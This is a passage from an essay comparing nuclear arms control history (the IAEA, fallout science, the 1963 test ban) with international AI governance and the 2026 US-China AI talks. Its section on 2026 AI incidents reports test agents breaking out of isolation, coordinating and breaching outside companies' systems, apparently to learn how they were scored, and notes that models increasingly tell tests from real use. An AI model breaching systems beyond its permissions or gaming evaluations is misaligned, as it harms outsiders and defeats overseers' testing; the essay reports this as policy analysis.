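A state that asked the IAEA for material, equipment or advice had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and to let the agency check. Inspectors could review the design of a plant and demand records. The Statute gave them access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the project. These rights were strong, but they applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that states had asked it to safeguard. The system did not cover the bombs of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, or the plants that made them.

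| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) | Baruch Plan (1946) | Soviet plan (1946) | IAEA Statute (1956) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that can make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them | States keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States hands them over in stages | The United States gives them up after controls are in place | States destroy them within three months | Not covered |
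| Response to a violation | Early warning, since others have plants too | Punishment without a veto | Each state applies its own laws | The agency withdraws its help and reports to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

In this exchange, poorer countries got training and equipment, and the Soviet Union got a seat on the governing board and a chance to present itself as their friend. The Americans could export reactors with less fear of feeding a weapons program. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) asks whether an AI body could likewise both promote and control the technology. Such a body would need to offer something that states want and cannot easily get elsewhere, which the early IAEA often lacked.

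### A weak agency

The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but few states drew on these stocks, since they could get reactors and fuel directly from a supplier. The United States had signed dozens of bilateral agreements since 1955 and usually checked compliance itself. Some suppliers set very few conditions. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor in return for a promise of peaceful use, with no international inspection. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

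The agency's first safeguards covered three tonnes of natural uranium, which Japan requested for a research reactor and Canada supplied. The agency had no general rules in 1959, so it wrote terms for that one delivery. It adopted general rules in 1961, over objections from the Soviet bloc and India, but they applied only to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which excluded almost every power station.

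Around 1963, Soviet delegates began to support the safeguards they had been resisting. Historians usually connect this change with Moscow's fear that West Germany would get the bomb and with its break with China, whose bomb program had benefited from Soviet help in the 1950s. Both gave the Soviet Union an interest in checking what recipients of nuclear aid did. In 1964 the agency extended its rules to large reactors, and in 1965 it replaced those rules with a broader system, which it soon extended to plants that separate plutonium. Even then, a state could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another without them.

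### Rivals who inspected others

The leading powers distrusted each other when states agreed to create the IAEA, which refutes the claim that such distrust must prevent an international agency. In some respects the obstacle was worse than it is now. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judged that the great powers of the 1940s had less information about each other than today's do, and much more directly opposed interests.

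But the superpowers could found the agency despite their distrust because neither had to let inspectors near its own weapons program, and each gained if the agency made it harder for other countries to start one. This is a good precedent for an agreement in which the United States and China set conditions on what they supply to third countries. It is weak evidence of whether they would accept limits on their own most advanced models, which many supporters of an AI treaty want. Zaidi and Dafoe give a reason to think that would be harder. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security, but no comparable plateau is visible for AI.

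Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the IAEA as a model for AI despite this history. They credit its success to American leadership and a secretariat independent enough to contradict Washington over Iraq in 2003. That describes the agency after decades of growth. The more modest case for copying its founding is that a weak body can build up staff and methods before governments are ready to give it a larger task. The IAEA had about a decade to do this before the NPT greatly expanded its work, but Backovsky and Bryson themselves say AI can't wait twelve years for a control regime.

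### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun with a dialogue on AI, a much smaller step than founding an agency. The first session was held in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

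The closest nuclear parallel to the planned US-China AI incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline let the two governments exchange messages but did not limit their weapons. The AI channel might let one government assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion into the other's computers was not a deliberate attack. In mid-November, however, analysts were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, officials might not learn of the incidents they would need to report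 through the channel.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, set out wider aims on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would concern the rivals' own technology, which the early IAEA did not cover, but it would not oblige anyone to use the methods. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments also discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

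Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

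Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. China threatened countermeasures. In the 1950s, by contrast, both superpowers had their own fissile material and could act together as suppliers. Washington now uses its control of advanced chips against the other main party to the talks, so Beijing has reason to see a chip-based agreement as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

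Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, partly because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union was also catching up in the 1950s, and it still joined the IAEA, though almost three years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the approval of the Statute. The US and China, by contrast, scheduled their second AI dialogue for 27 November, about two months after the first, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

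## How experts disputed nuclear dangers and governments acted anyway

Scientists argued about nuclear dangers for decades, and governments acted before the experts agreed. Before 1945, scientists disputed whether anyone could build an atomic bomb. In the 1950s, they disputed how much harm radioactive fallout from weapons tests caused and how likely a power reactor was to have a catastrophic accident. This history is relevant to the objection that the dangers of AI are too uncertain to justify international controls. Afina and Lewis, for example, want to examine fears of an AI catastrophe step by step as evidence comes in, and they warn that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm.

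### Whether a bomb was possible

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Even after the discovery of fission five years later, Niels Bohr doubted that any country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that about a kilogram would be enough. Their figure was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it led the British government to investigate, and the British findings helped persuade the United States to build a bomb. Some officials were still skeptical as late as 1945, including Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, who told Truman that year that the bomb would never go off.

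The first test, in July 1945, showed that the atomic bomb worked. By then the American and British governments had spent years trying to build it before Germany did, without knowing whether it would work. No government had tried to restrict the weapon, so this dispute offers no precedent for restraint.

### Castle Bravo and the official reassurances

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The explosion sucked up pulverized coral, which fell as radioactive fallout on 236 Marshall Islanders, 28 American military personnel and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat,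 the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*).

The boat reached port two weeks later with a sick crew, and the Japanese press told the world about the test. In Washington, the matter was handled by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both developed nuclear weapons and had to protect the public from them. On 31 March its chairman, Lewis L. Strauss, denied that the test had ever been out of control (*Statement by Lewis L. Strauss*, 1954). Documents collected by the National Security Archive contradict or undercut much of what he said.

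| Strauss's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The boat must have been well inside the danger area | It was 14 miles outside |
| The wind shifted and carried fallout to the inhabited islands | A US government study of 2013 found that the explosion itself dumped fallout nearby |
| The task force promptly evacuated the islanders | It took two days, while large amounts of debris fell on them |
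| The crew's blood counts resembled those of American weather staff, who had no burns | By May the AEC's own medical division thought that some of the crew might not recover |
| The only contaminated fish were in the boat's hold | By July an American cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan |

Strauss could not have known in March about the tuna or the later medical assessment, but officials kept both quiet once they learned of them. In September one of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died of a liver illness that the radiation may have aggravated. The United States paid Japan $2 million in compensation the following January.

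Strauss also said fallout over the United States was far below any level that could harm people, animals or crops. A year later he was still saying that the Nevada tests had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to *Dangers from Tests*, a news report from Washington. Geneticists could accept that the addition was small and still reject his conclusion that it was harmless. They had known since 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and had found no dose too small to cause them. Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for that discovery, was one of the first to speak out. The AEC kept him off the American delegation to the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, on the grounds that his paper mentioned Hiroshima.

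### A safe dose or a straight line

The AEC's doctors assumed that radiation has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Many poisons work this way, because the body can break down small amounts. One sleeping pill a night does little damage, but a month's supply taken at once can kill. The geneticists held that any amount of radiation has some chance of altering a gene, so harm rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe.

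Until 1957 the geneticists worried mainly about future generations. That May, Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), published a paper in *Science* that applied the same reasoning to leukemia in living people. Lewis compared four groups: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, patients given X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants given them for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. He estimated that each rad, a unit of absorbed radiation dose, caused 2 extra cases of leukemia a year per million people. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003), an undergraduate thesis that draws on interviews with Lewis, tells the story and takes his side.

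Lewis found no sign of a threshold in these groups, and he could explain why there might not be one. If a mutation in a single body cell can start a cancer, cancers should increase with dose just as mutations do. In a 1955 memo, however, he had called a simple straight-line relationship between dose and leukemia unlikely.

The evidence was weakest at low doses, which were the ones that mattered for fallout. Lewis had only one small set of data below 100 rad. When he testified to Congress in June 1957, he said that assuming risk rose in a straight line with dose was the only prudent course in the absence of other information. Jacob Furth, the president of the American Association for Cancer Research, called the claim that every dose causes cancer "mere speculation" and thought the evidence pointed the other way. Shields Warren, who had directed the AEC's biology and medicine division, dismissed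 the low-dose results as statistically insignificant. When senators questioned him, he conceded that the level of strontium-90 the AEC called safe was also an educated guess.

More data of the same kind would not have settled the argument. Lewis told the committee that fallout at the 1957 rate would eventually kill about 10 Americans a year through leukemia. That was too few to detect, because more than 10,000 were already dying of it annually, and a number that size varies by about a hundred through chance alone. Animal experiments did not settle the argument either. In 1958 Miriam Finkel, of Argonne National Laboratory, inferred from mice that people probably had a threshold for harm from strontium-90, at least 25,000 times the average amount they then carried from fallout. Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Caltech, and his colleague Barclay Kamb disputed her inference within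 months in *The effects of strontium-90 on mice* (1959).

### The same dose, thousands of deaths or none

If fallout gives everyone on earth 0.001 rad a year, the figure Lewis used for the United States, each person receives 0.03 rad over 30 years. The table applies Lewis's estimate to a world population of 3 billion, roughly that of 1960, and compares it with a threshold of 50 rad, close to the one many leukemia specialists then gave.

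| | Straight line | Threshold at 50 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Dose per person | 0.03 rad | 0.03 rad |
| Added risk of leukemia per person per year | 1 in 17 million | 0 |
| Added cases per year among 3 billion people | 180 | 0 |
| Added cases over the next 30 years, if the dose stays at 0.03 rad | 5,400 | 0 |

Leukemia was almost always fatal at the time, so the number of cases is close to the number of deaths. The same calculation for 170 million Americans gives about 10 cases a year, as Lewis told Congress. Natural radiation adds roughly 3 rad over 30 years, but the total dose is still far below the 50-rad threshold, so the threshold model predicts none of the straight-line model's 5,400 cases.

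*An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), a working paper that United Nations staff wrote with a group of experts, multiplies dose by population and by a constant for the risk per unit of dose. If harm is proportional to dose, it does not matter when people receive the dose. Each year of testing at a given rate adds the same number of eventual injuries, although many of them come decades later because debris stays in the stratosphere for years. If radiation causes harm only above a threshold, the calculation is more complicated, because one must work out whether a person's total dose from all sources ever exceeds that threshold.

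The paper lists 16 steps between putting strontium-90 into the stratosphere and estimating the dose to bone marrow, and most of them required an assumption. Estimates of the constant for genetic harm ranged from 43 to 1,710 affected people per million for each unit of dose. So even scientists who agreed that harm rose in a straight line with dose could differ by a factor of 40 on how many people the tests would harm.

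### Pauling against Libby and Teller

Fallout posed a tiny risk to each person but reached an enormous population, so each side could cite either the individual risk or the total deaths, whichever suited it. In April 1957 Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, called for an end to testing. Willard Libby, a chemist on the AEC, replied that the risk was extremely small compared with others that people accept. Living in a house made of certain kinds of brick, he wrote, could expose someone to far more radiation than fallout did. Pauling, who instead multiplied the risk by the population, had already told a Chicago audience that one British hydrogen bomb test would cause 1,000 deaths from leukemia.

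Libby's letter also conceded that no scientist claimed there was no risk, whereas Strauss had said in 1954 that fallout at the levels found in the United States could not be harmful in any way. Libby's main argument was that the risk was worth taking to defend the free world. Harrison Brown, a Caltech geochemist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, answered that people all over the world would die from tests that a few nations had chosen to conduct, and that those who wanted to test should have to prove the tests safe. More data on leukemia could not have resolved this disagreement.

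In May 1957, Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and he later presented 11,021 signatures from 49 countries to the United Nations. A third of the signers were biologists. Pauling claimed to speak for most of the world's scientists, but according to the historian Robert Divine, whom Caron cites, most leading American scientists had not signed. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television in February 1958. Teller said that nobody had proved any harm from such small doses, and that they might even be beneficial.

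George Beadle, who chaired Caltech's biology division, noticed that people's views of the biology tended to follow their views of the arms race. Those who thought more bombs would prevent war treated the hazard as negligible, while those who thought they would bring war defended their position with arguments that only sounded scientific. Beadle himself thought the human data fitted either a straight line or a threshold.

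### A committee that agreed on the science

In December 1955, on an American initiative, the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). In 1958 its members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted a report unanimously, except for one paragraph about ending nuclear tests. The majority wrote that ending contamination from nuclear explosions and avoiding unnecessary medical X-rays would both benefit health, and left the decisions to governments. The Soviet Union wanted a more direct demand to stop testing.

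Governments were involved in the wording. The US State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, which the American mission to the UN sent during the drafting, shows that the department considered a Belgian version of the paragraph the best it could get. The telegram also gives a provisional estimate that, under the draft report's most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing might cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukemia a year.

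The shared report did little to bring the two powers together on policy, as speeches at the United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958) that December show. The American delegate stressed that the report's estimates were tentative and discussed its value to doctors and safety officials. The Soviet delegate said it implied 3.75 million cases of leukemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. Both nevertheless voted to continue the work of the scientific committee that wrote the report. Sweden's delegate thought the quarrel over testing was mainly about whether that committee had a mandate to discuss it.

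Even the measurements were incomplete. India's delegate complained that countries reported quite different values for strontium-90 and that the committee had no information from a large part of the world. But more sampling could reduce these problems. The United States had helped set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries and had analyzed about 25,000 samples.

At a ceremony for UNSCEAR's fiftieth anniversary, a speaker quoted by the IAEA credited the committee's early reports with laying the scientific foundation for the treaties against atmospheric testing. The speaker may have overstated the committee's role, as people often do at anniversaries, and the committee never told governments to stop testing. But it made it hard for any government to deny that fallout was worldwide and that its own tests added to it.

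### Strontium in children's teeth

Strontium-90 did more than any other substance to make the public care about the dispute. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth, especially those of growing children, and strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Cows ate contaminated grass and children drank the milk. The AEC measured the contamination in "sunshine units", a name that a congressional subcommittee dropped in 1957 because it seemed designed to mislead.

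In December 1958 a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began asking families to send in their children's baby teeth. They eventually collected about 300,000. Baby teeth form before birth and in infancy, so the strontium-90 in each tooth shows how much reached the child during that period. The first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen steadily among children born in the early 1950s.

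The survey measured exposure and could not show that any child would become ill, so people who believed in a threshold could accept all its figures. It still had a considerable political effect, because parents could now object to bomb debris in their children's bodies without understanding the dispute over dose. According to Caltech, SANE, a new campaign against nuclear testing, used Lewis's work in its publicity. Such protests helped produce the 1963 treaty, which moved tests underground. That removed most of the fallout, so governments never had to choose between the threshold and straight-line models, which scientists still debate for very low doses.

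### How likely a reactor accident was

In March 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study of reactor accidents. No large power reactor had yet had a disastrous accident, so the researchers imagined one upwind of a city. In the worst case, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage.

They had no good way to estimate how likely this was. Experts who were willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major accident at each large reactor somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With 100 reactors, that means somewhere between one accident every thousand years and one every ten million years. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, since they also depend on expert judgment about an event that has never happened.

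Congress acted within months, but in the industry's favor. The Price-Anderson Act limited the total compensation for any one accident to $560 million, less than a tenth of the worst-case damage, and the government promised to pay most of it. A European convention on compensation followed in 1960 and an international one in 1963. Treaties on reporting and preventing accidents took much longer. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed to notify each other of serious accidents. They adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994. Of the three disputes, this one gives the least reason to hope that states will restrain AI before a disaster.

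### What Hiroshima had already shown

Governments can limit a danger before experts agree about it, as they did with nuclear fallout. Physicians and geneticists disagreed about whether low doses of radiation did any harm, but the main testing powers still stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

The limits on nuclear testing do not show that governments would limit a technology whose capacity for catastrophe is itself in doubt. Nobody in the 1950s doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities or that heavy radiation killed people. Even Lewis's estimate for small doses relied on data from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has had no comparable event to establish its worst case. Governments also had reasons unrelated to leukemia for ending atmospheric tests, including the wish to slow the arms race.

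The Baruch Plan failed only a year or so after the bombings, which supports Röhrlich's view that the shock of Hiroshima did not by itself lead governments to control nuclear weapons. It does not show whether the shock was necessary, because every nuclear agreement came after Hiroshima.

The comparison may also depend on which AI danger people have in mind. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI with nuclear winter, the disruption of climate and food supplies that could follow a nuclear war, rather than with a sudden attack. It cites disinformation and political polarization as disruptions already under way. Fallout is a closer precedent than the bombing of Hiroshima for such harms, which are spread thinly over many people and hard to trace to a cause.

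AI's nearest equivalent to UNSCEAR's report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel. Like UNSCEAR, it summarizes the science and leaves policy to governments. It found that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely AI systems were to escape control.

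The AI panel has much less to measure. Any competent laboratory could test milk or rain for strontium-90 without the cooperation of the country that set off the bomb, and the isotope decayed at the same rate whether or not anyone was measuring it. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased AI model need the developer's permission. The report also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

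### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

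These incidents resemble Castle Bravo more than Hiroshima. In both cases a test affected outsiders because its planners had misjudged what they were testing or how well they had contained it. But Bravo made islanders and fishermen seriously ill, and no comparable injuries are known from the AI incidents. The *Foreign Affairs* essay carried by Minval calls the meaning of the AI incidents ambiguous, but argues that the world cannot wait for AI's equivalent of Hiroshima to act.

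The incidents do change part of the dispute by showing that AI agents can break into outside systems when nobody has told them to. A skeptic can still blame badly designed tests and expect better ones to solve the problem, while someone more worried can reply that developers will keep making such mistakes with more capable models. Neither can use intrusions that did limited damage to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

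Lewis faced the opposite problem, because he knew what large doses did and had to estimate the effect of small ones. If his straight-line estimate was wrong, it would at most overstate a harm that was small for each person. Researchers who reason from the 2026 incidents know the small events and have to estimate the large ones. An error could lead them to predict a catastrophe that could never happen or to miss a real risk of one.

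## How the 1963 test ban got round the deadlock over inspections

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. The talks stalled over on-site inspections, in which foreign inspectors would visit places where someone might have set off a bomb underground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided inspections by leaving out underground tests and banning only the tests that the three governments could detect from outside each other's territory.

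### How outsiders detect a test

Explosions in the air are the easiest to detect. They give off a burst of radio waves and a deep sound wave that instruments can pick up at great distances, and the wind carries radioactive debris to where aircraft can collect it. Sound travels even better in the sea, where governments listen with underwater microphones. Satellites can detect the X-rays and other radiation from a bomb in space. The United States launched its first satellites for this purpose in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect.

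If a bomb explodes deep enough underground, the rock traps the debris, and the only signals that get out are seismic waves, ground vibrations that earthquakes also produce. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test to contain all its debris, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable in size to Rainier's, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical dispute.

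In 1958 seismologists had only one accepted way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. This method works only if the first movement stands out from the background trembling of the ground, and with small events it often doesn't. The record could also be faked easily. Switching a few wires at a station would make an upward movement appear as a downward one, and an explosion look like an earthquake, so Western experts did not want to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

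### The Geneva experts and their network

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. Eisenhower had proposed the meeting, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Rainier was still the only underground nuclear explosion available as evidence.

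The number of monitoring posts depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, wanted five posts to record the first movement of any event equivalent to a kiloton or more, and calculated that this would take about 650 posts worldwide. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

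The conference recommended a network much like Penney's, with 170 to 180 land posts. It accepted that inspectors would have to visit the sites of some events that the network could not identify. Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year at 5 kilotons and above, and the Americans about 100. The conference did not settle who would order a visit. The Western side wanted a visit after every suspicious event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

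### Reading the same data differently

In October 1958 the United States tested several more bombs underground in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. American officials concluded from the new seismic records that the Geneva network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. Experts from both sides met to discuss it in late 1959 and disagreed about almost everything, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

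The American and Soviet experts disagreed most about how strong a signal a bomb of a given size produces. Seismologists measure a signal by its magnitude, on a scale where each whole step up means waves ten times larger. The Americans fitted the formula M = 3.65 + log Y to the tests, where M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The Soviets left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A 1-kiloton bomb therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton bomb, while the Soviets concluded that only 3,000 were.

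Each side had a technical case. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko rejected readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometers from the explosions, because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from that zone and makes the signals look weak. The American statistician John Tukey replied that other statisticians would look strangely at anyone who discarded data this way. Barth found no sign that the American scientists were under orders to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. The Americans differed among themselves over whether to ban tests, but on the technical questions every scientist's position matched his nationality.

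The most influential American estimate of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests was badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three estimates, each of which pushed Romney's figure up. He overestimated the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above by a factor of nearly three, and he underestimated both the sensitivity of the proposed network and the strength of the signal from a bomb of a given yield.

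### Muffling a bomb in a cavity

Albert Latter, a physicist at the research organization RAND and Richard's brother, then described a way to cheat. A buried bomb normally crushes the rock around it, which turns much of its energy into seismic waves. If the bomb goes off in the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would produce the signal of a 1-kiloton bomb.

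Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, presented the theory alongside Latter and later wrote that the Russians seemed stunned by the implication that they would cheat on so large a scale. A US government panel put the likely reduction at only tenfold, but Romney still told Congress in 1963 that it could be 200-fold. In 1966, three years after the treaty, the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome and measured a reduction of about 70-fold.

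How much this would help a cheat depends on the site. Richards and Zavales give a later formula, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, for the main Soviet test area, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 5 is about 0.70, so a 5-kiloton explosion there has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.52, or about 5.0. Muffling it 70-fold reduces its signal to that of a 0.07-kiloton explosion. The logarithm of 0.07 is about −1.15, so the magnitude falls to 4.45 − 0.86, or about 3.6. At the American site in Nevada, the formula is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which gives lower magnitudes for both explosions.

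About 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur worldwide each year. As a rule of thumb, the number grows tenfold for each one-point drop in magnitude, and the other figures in the table are estimates based on this rule.

| 5-kiloton explosion | Magnitude | Earthquakes a year at least that strong |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, not muffled | 5.0 | 750 |
| Kazakhstan, muffled 70-fold | 3.6 | 19,000 |
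| Nevada, not muffled | 4.5 | 2,400 |
| Nevada, muffled 70-fold | 3.0 | 75,000 |

Muffling the Kazakhstan explosion therefore hides it among about 25 times as many earthquakes. That comparison uses worldwide totals, but most of those earthquakes could not be mistaken for Soviet tests because they happen in other countries, under the sea or deeper than anyone can drill. In 1962 American researchers lowered their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more from 600 a year to about 170.

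Digging the cavity is also difficult. In 1962 American planners expected a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, and they weren't even trying to keep the work secret.

### A moratorium without inspectors

While the experts argued, the three powers stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, and Eisenhower called it a gimmick. The day after the Geneva conference closed, he offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October. All three governments kept testing in the weeks before the talks, and the Soviet Union continued until 3 November. None of them then tested for nearly three years.

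France, which was not part of the moratorium, carried out its first tests, and in May 1961 the Soviet Union warned that these might force it to resume testing. On 30 August, during a crisis over Berlin, it announced that it would resume, and two days later it exploded the first bomb of its largest test series. A panel under Bethe concluded that much of the research for the series had been done during the moratorium. The American weapons laboratories, by contrast, had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. The United States resumed with a small underground test two weeks after the Soviet Union, and in 1961 and 1962 the two countries together exploded more than 200 weapons.

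CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organization, treats the moratorium as a success that ended in failure. The Soviet Union broke it with the 1961 test series, not by hiding a test. The real problem was the preparations for that series, which inspectors visiting the sites of suspicious tremors would not have found. The United States reached the same conclusion, and in 1962 it proposed that each side also be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites.

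### Three inspections or seven

The two sides came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. In February the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet government accepted the threshold, on condition that everyone also stopped smaller tests for the time being. It did not accept the 20 inspections. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris in May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, ending the chance of a treaty at that time.

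From then on the dispute was largely over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States asked for 20, then 12 to 20, then 8 to 10, and finally 7. Soviet negotiators offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past) reports that in April 1963 the American and British ambassadors were believed to have offered Khrushchev a total of 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

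A misunderstanding made the deadlock worse. Soviet officials said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told them in the autumn of 1962 that a very small number of inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. In a letter published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy told Khrushchev that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. Khrushchev may therefore have thought he was accepting an American offer, while Kennedy waited for him to make a concession.

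A simple calculation shows how much it mattered whether there were three inspections a year or seven. By 1962 American researchers expected only 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union. The calculation assumes that there were 12 in a given year, that some were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random and always recognized a test when they visited one.

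| Secret tests among the 12 events | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 4 | 75% | 99% |

Even three inspections would have made a series of secret tests risky, and developing a new weapon usually takes more than one test. Seven inspections would have been much better than three against a single test. No quota would have helped against explosions too small or too well muffled to register at all, which were the ones opponents of a ban talked about most.

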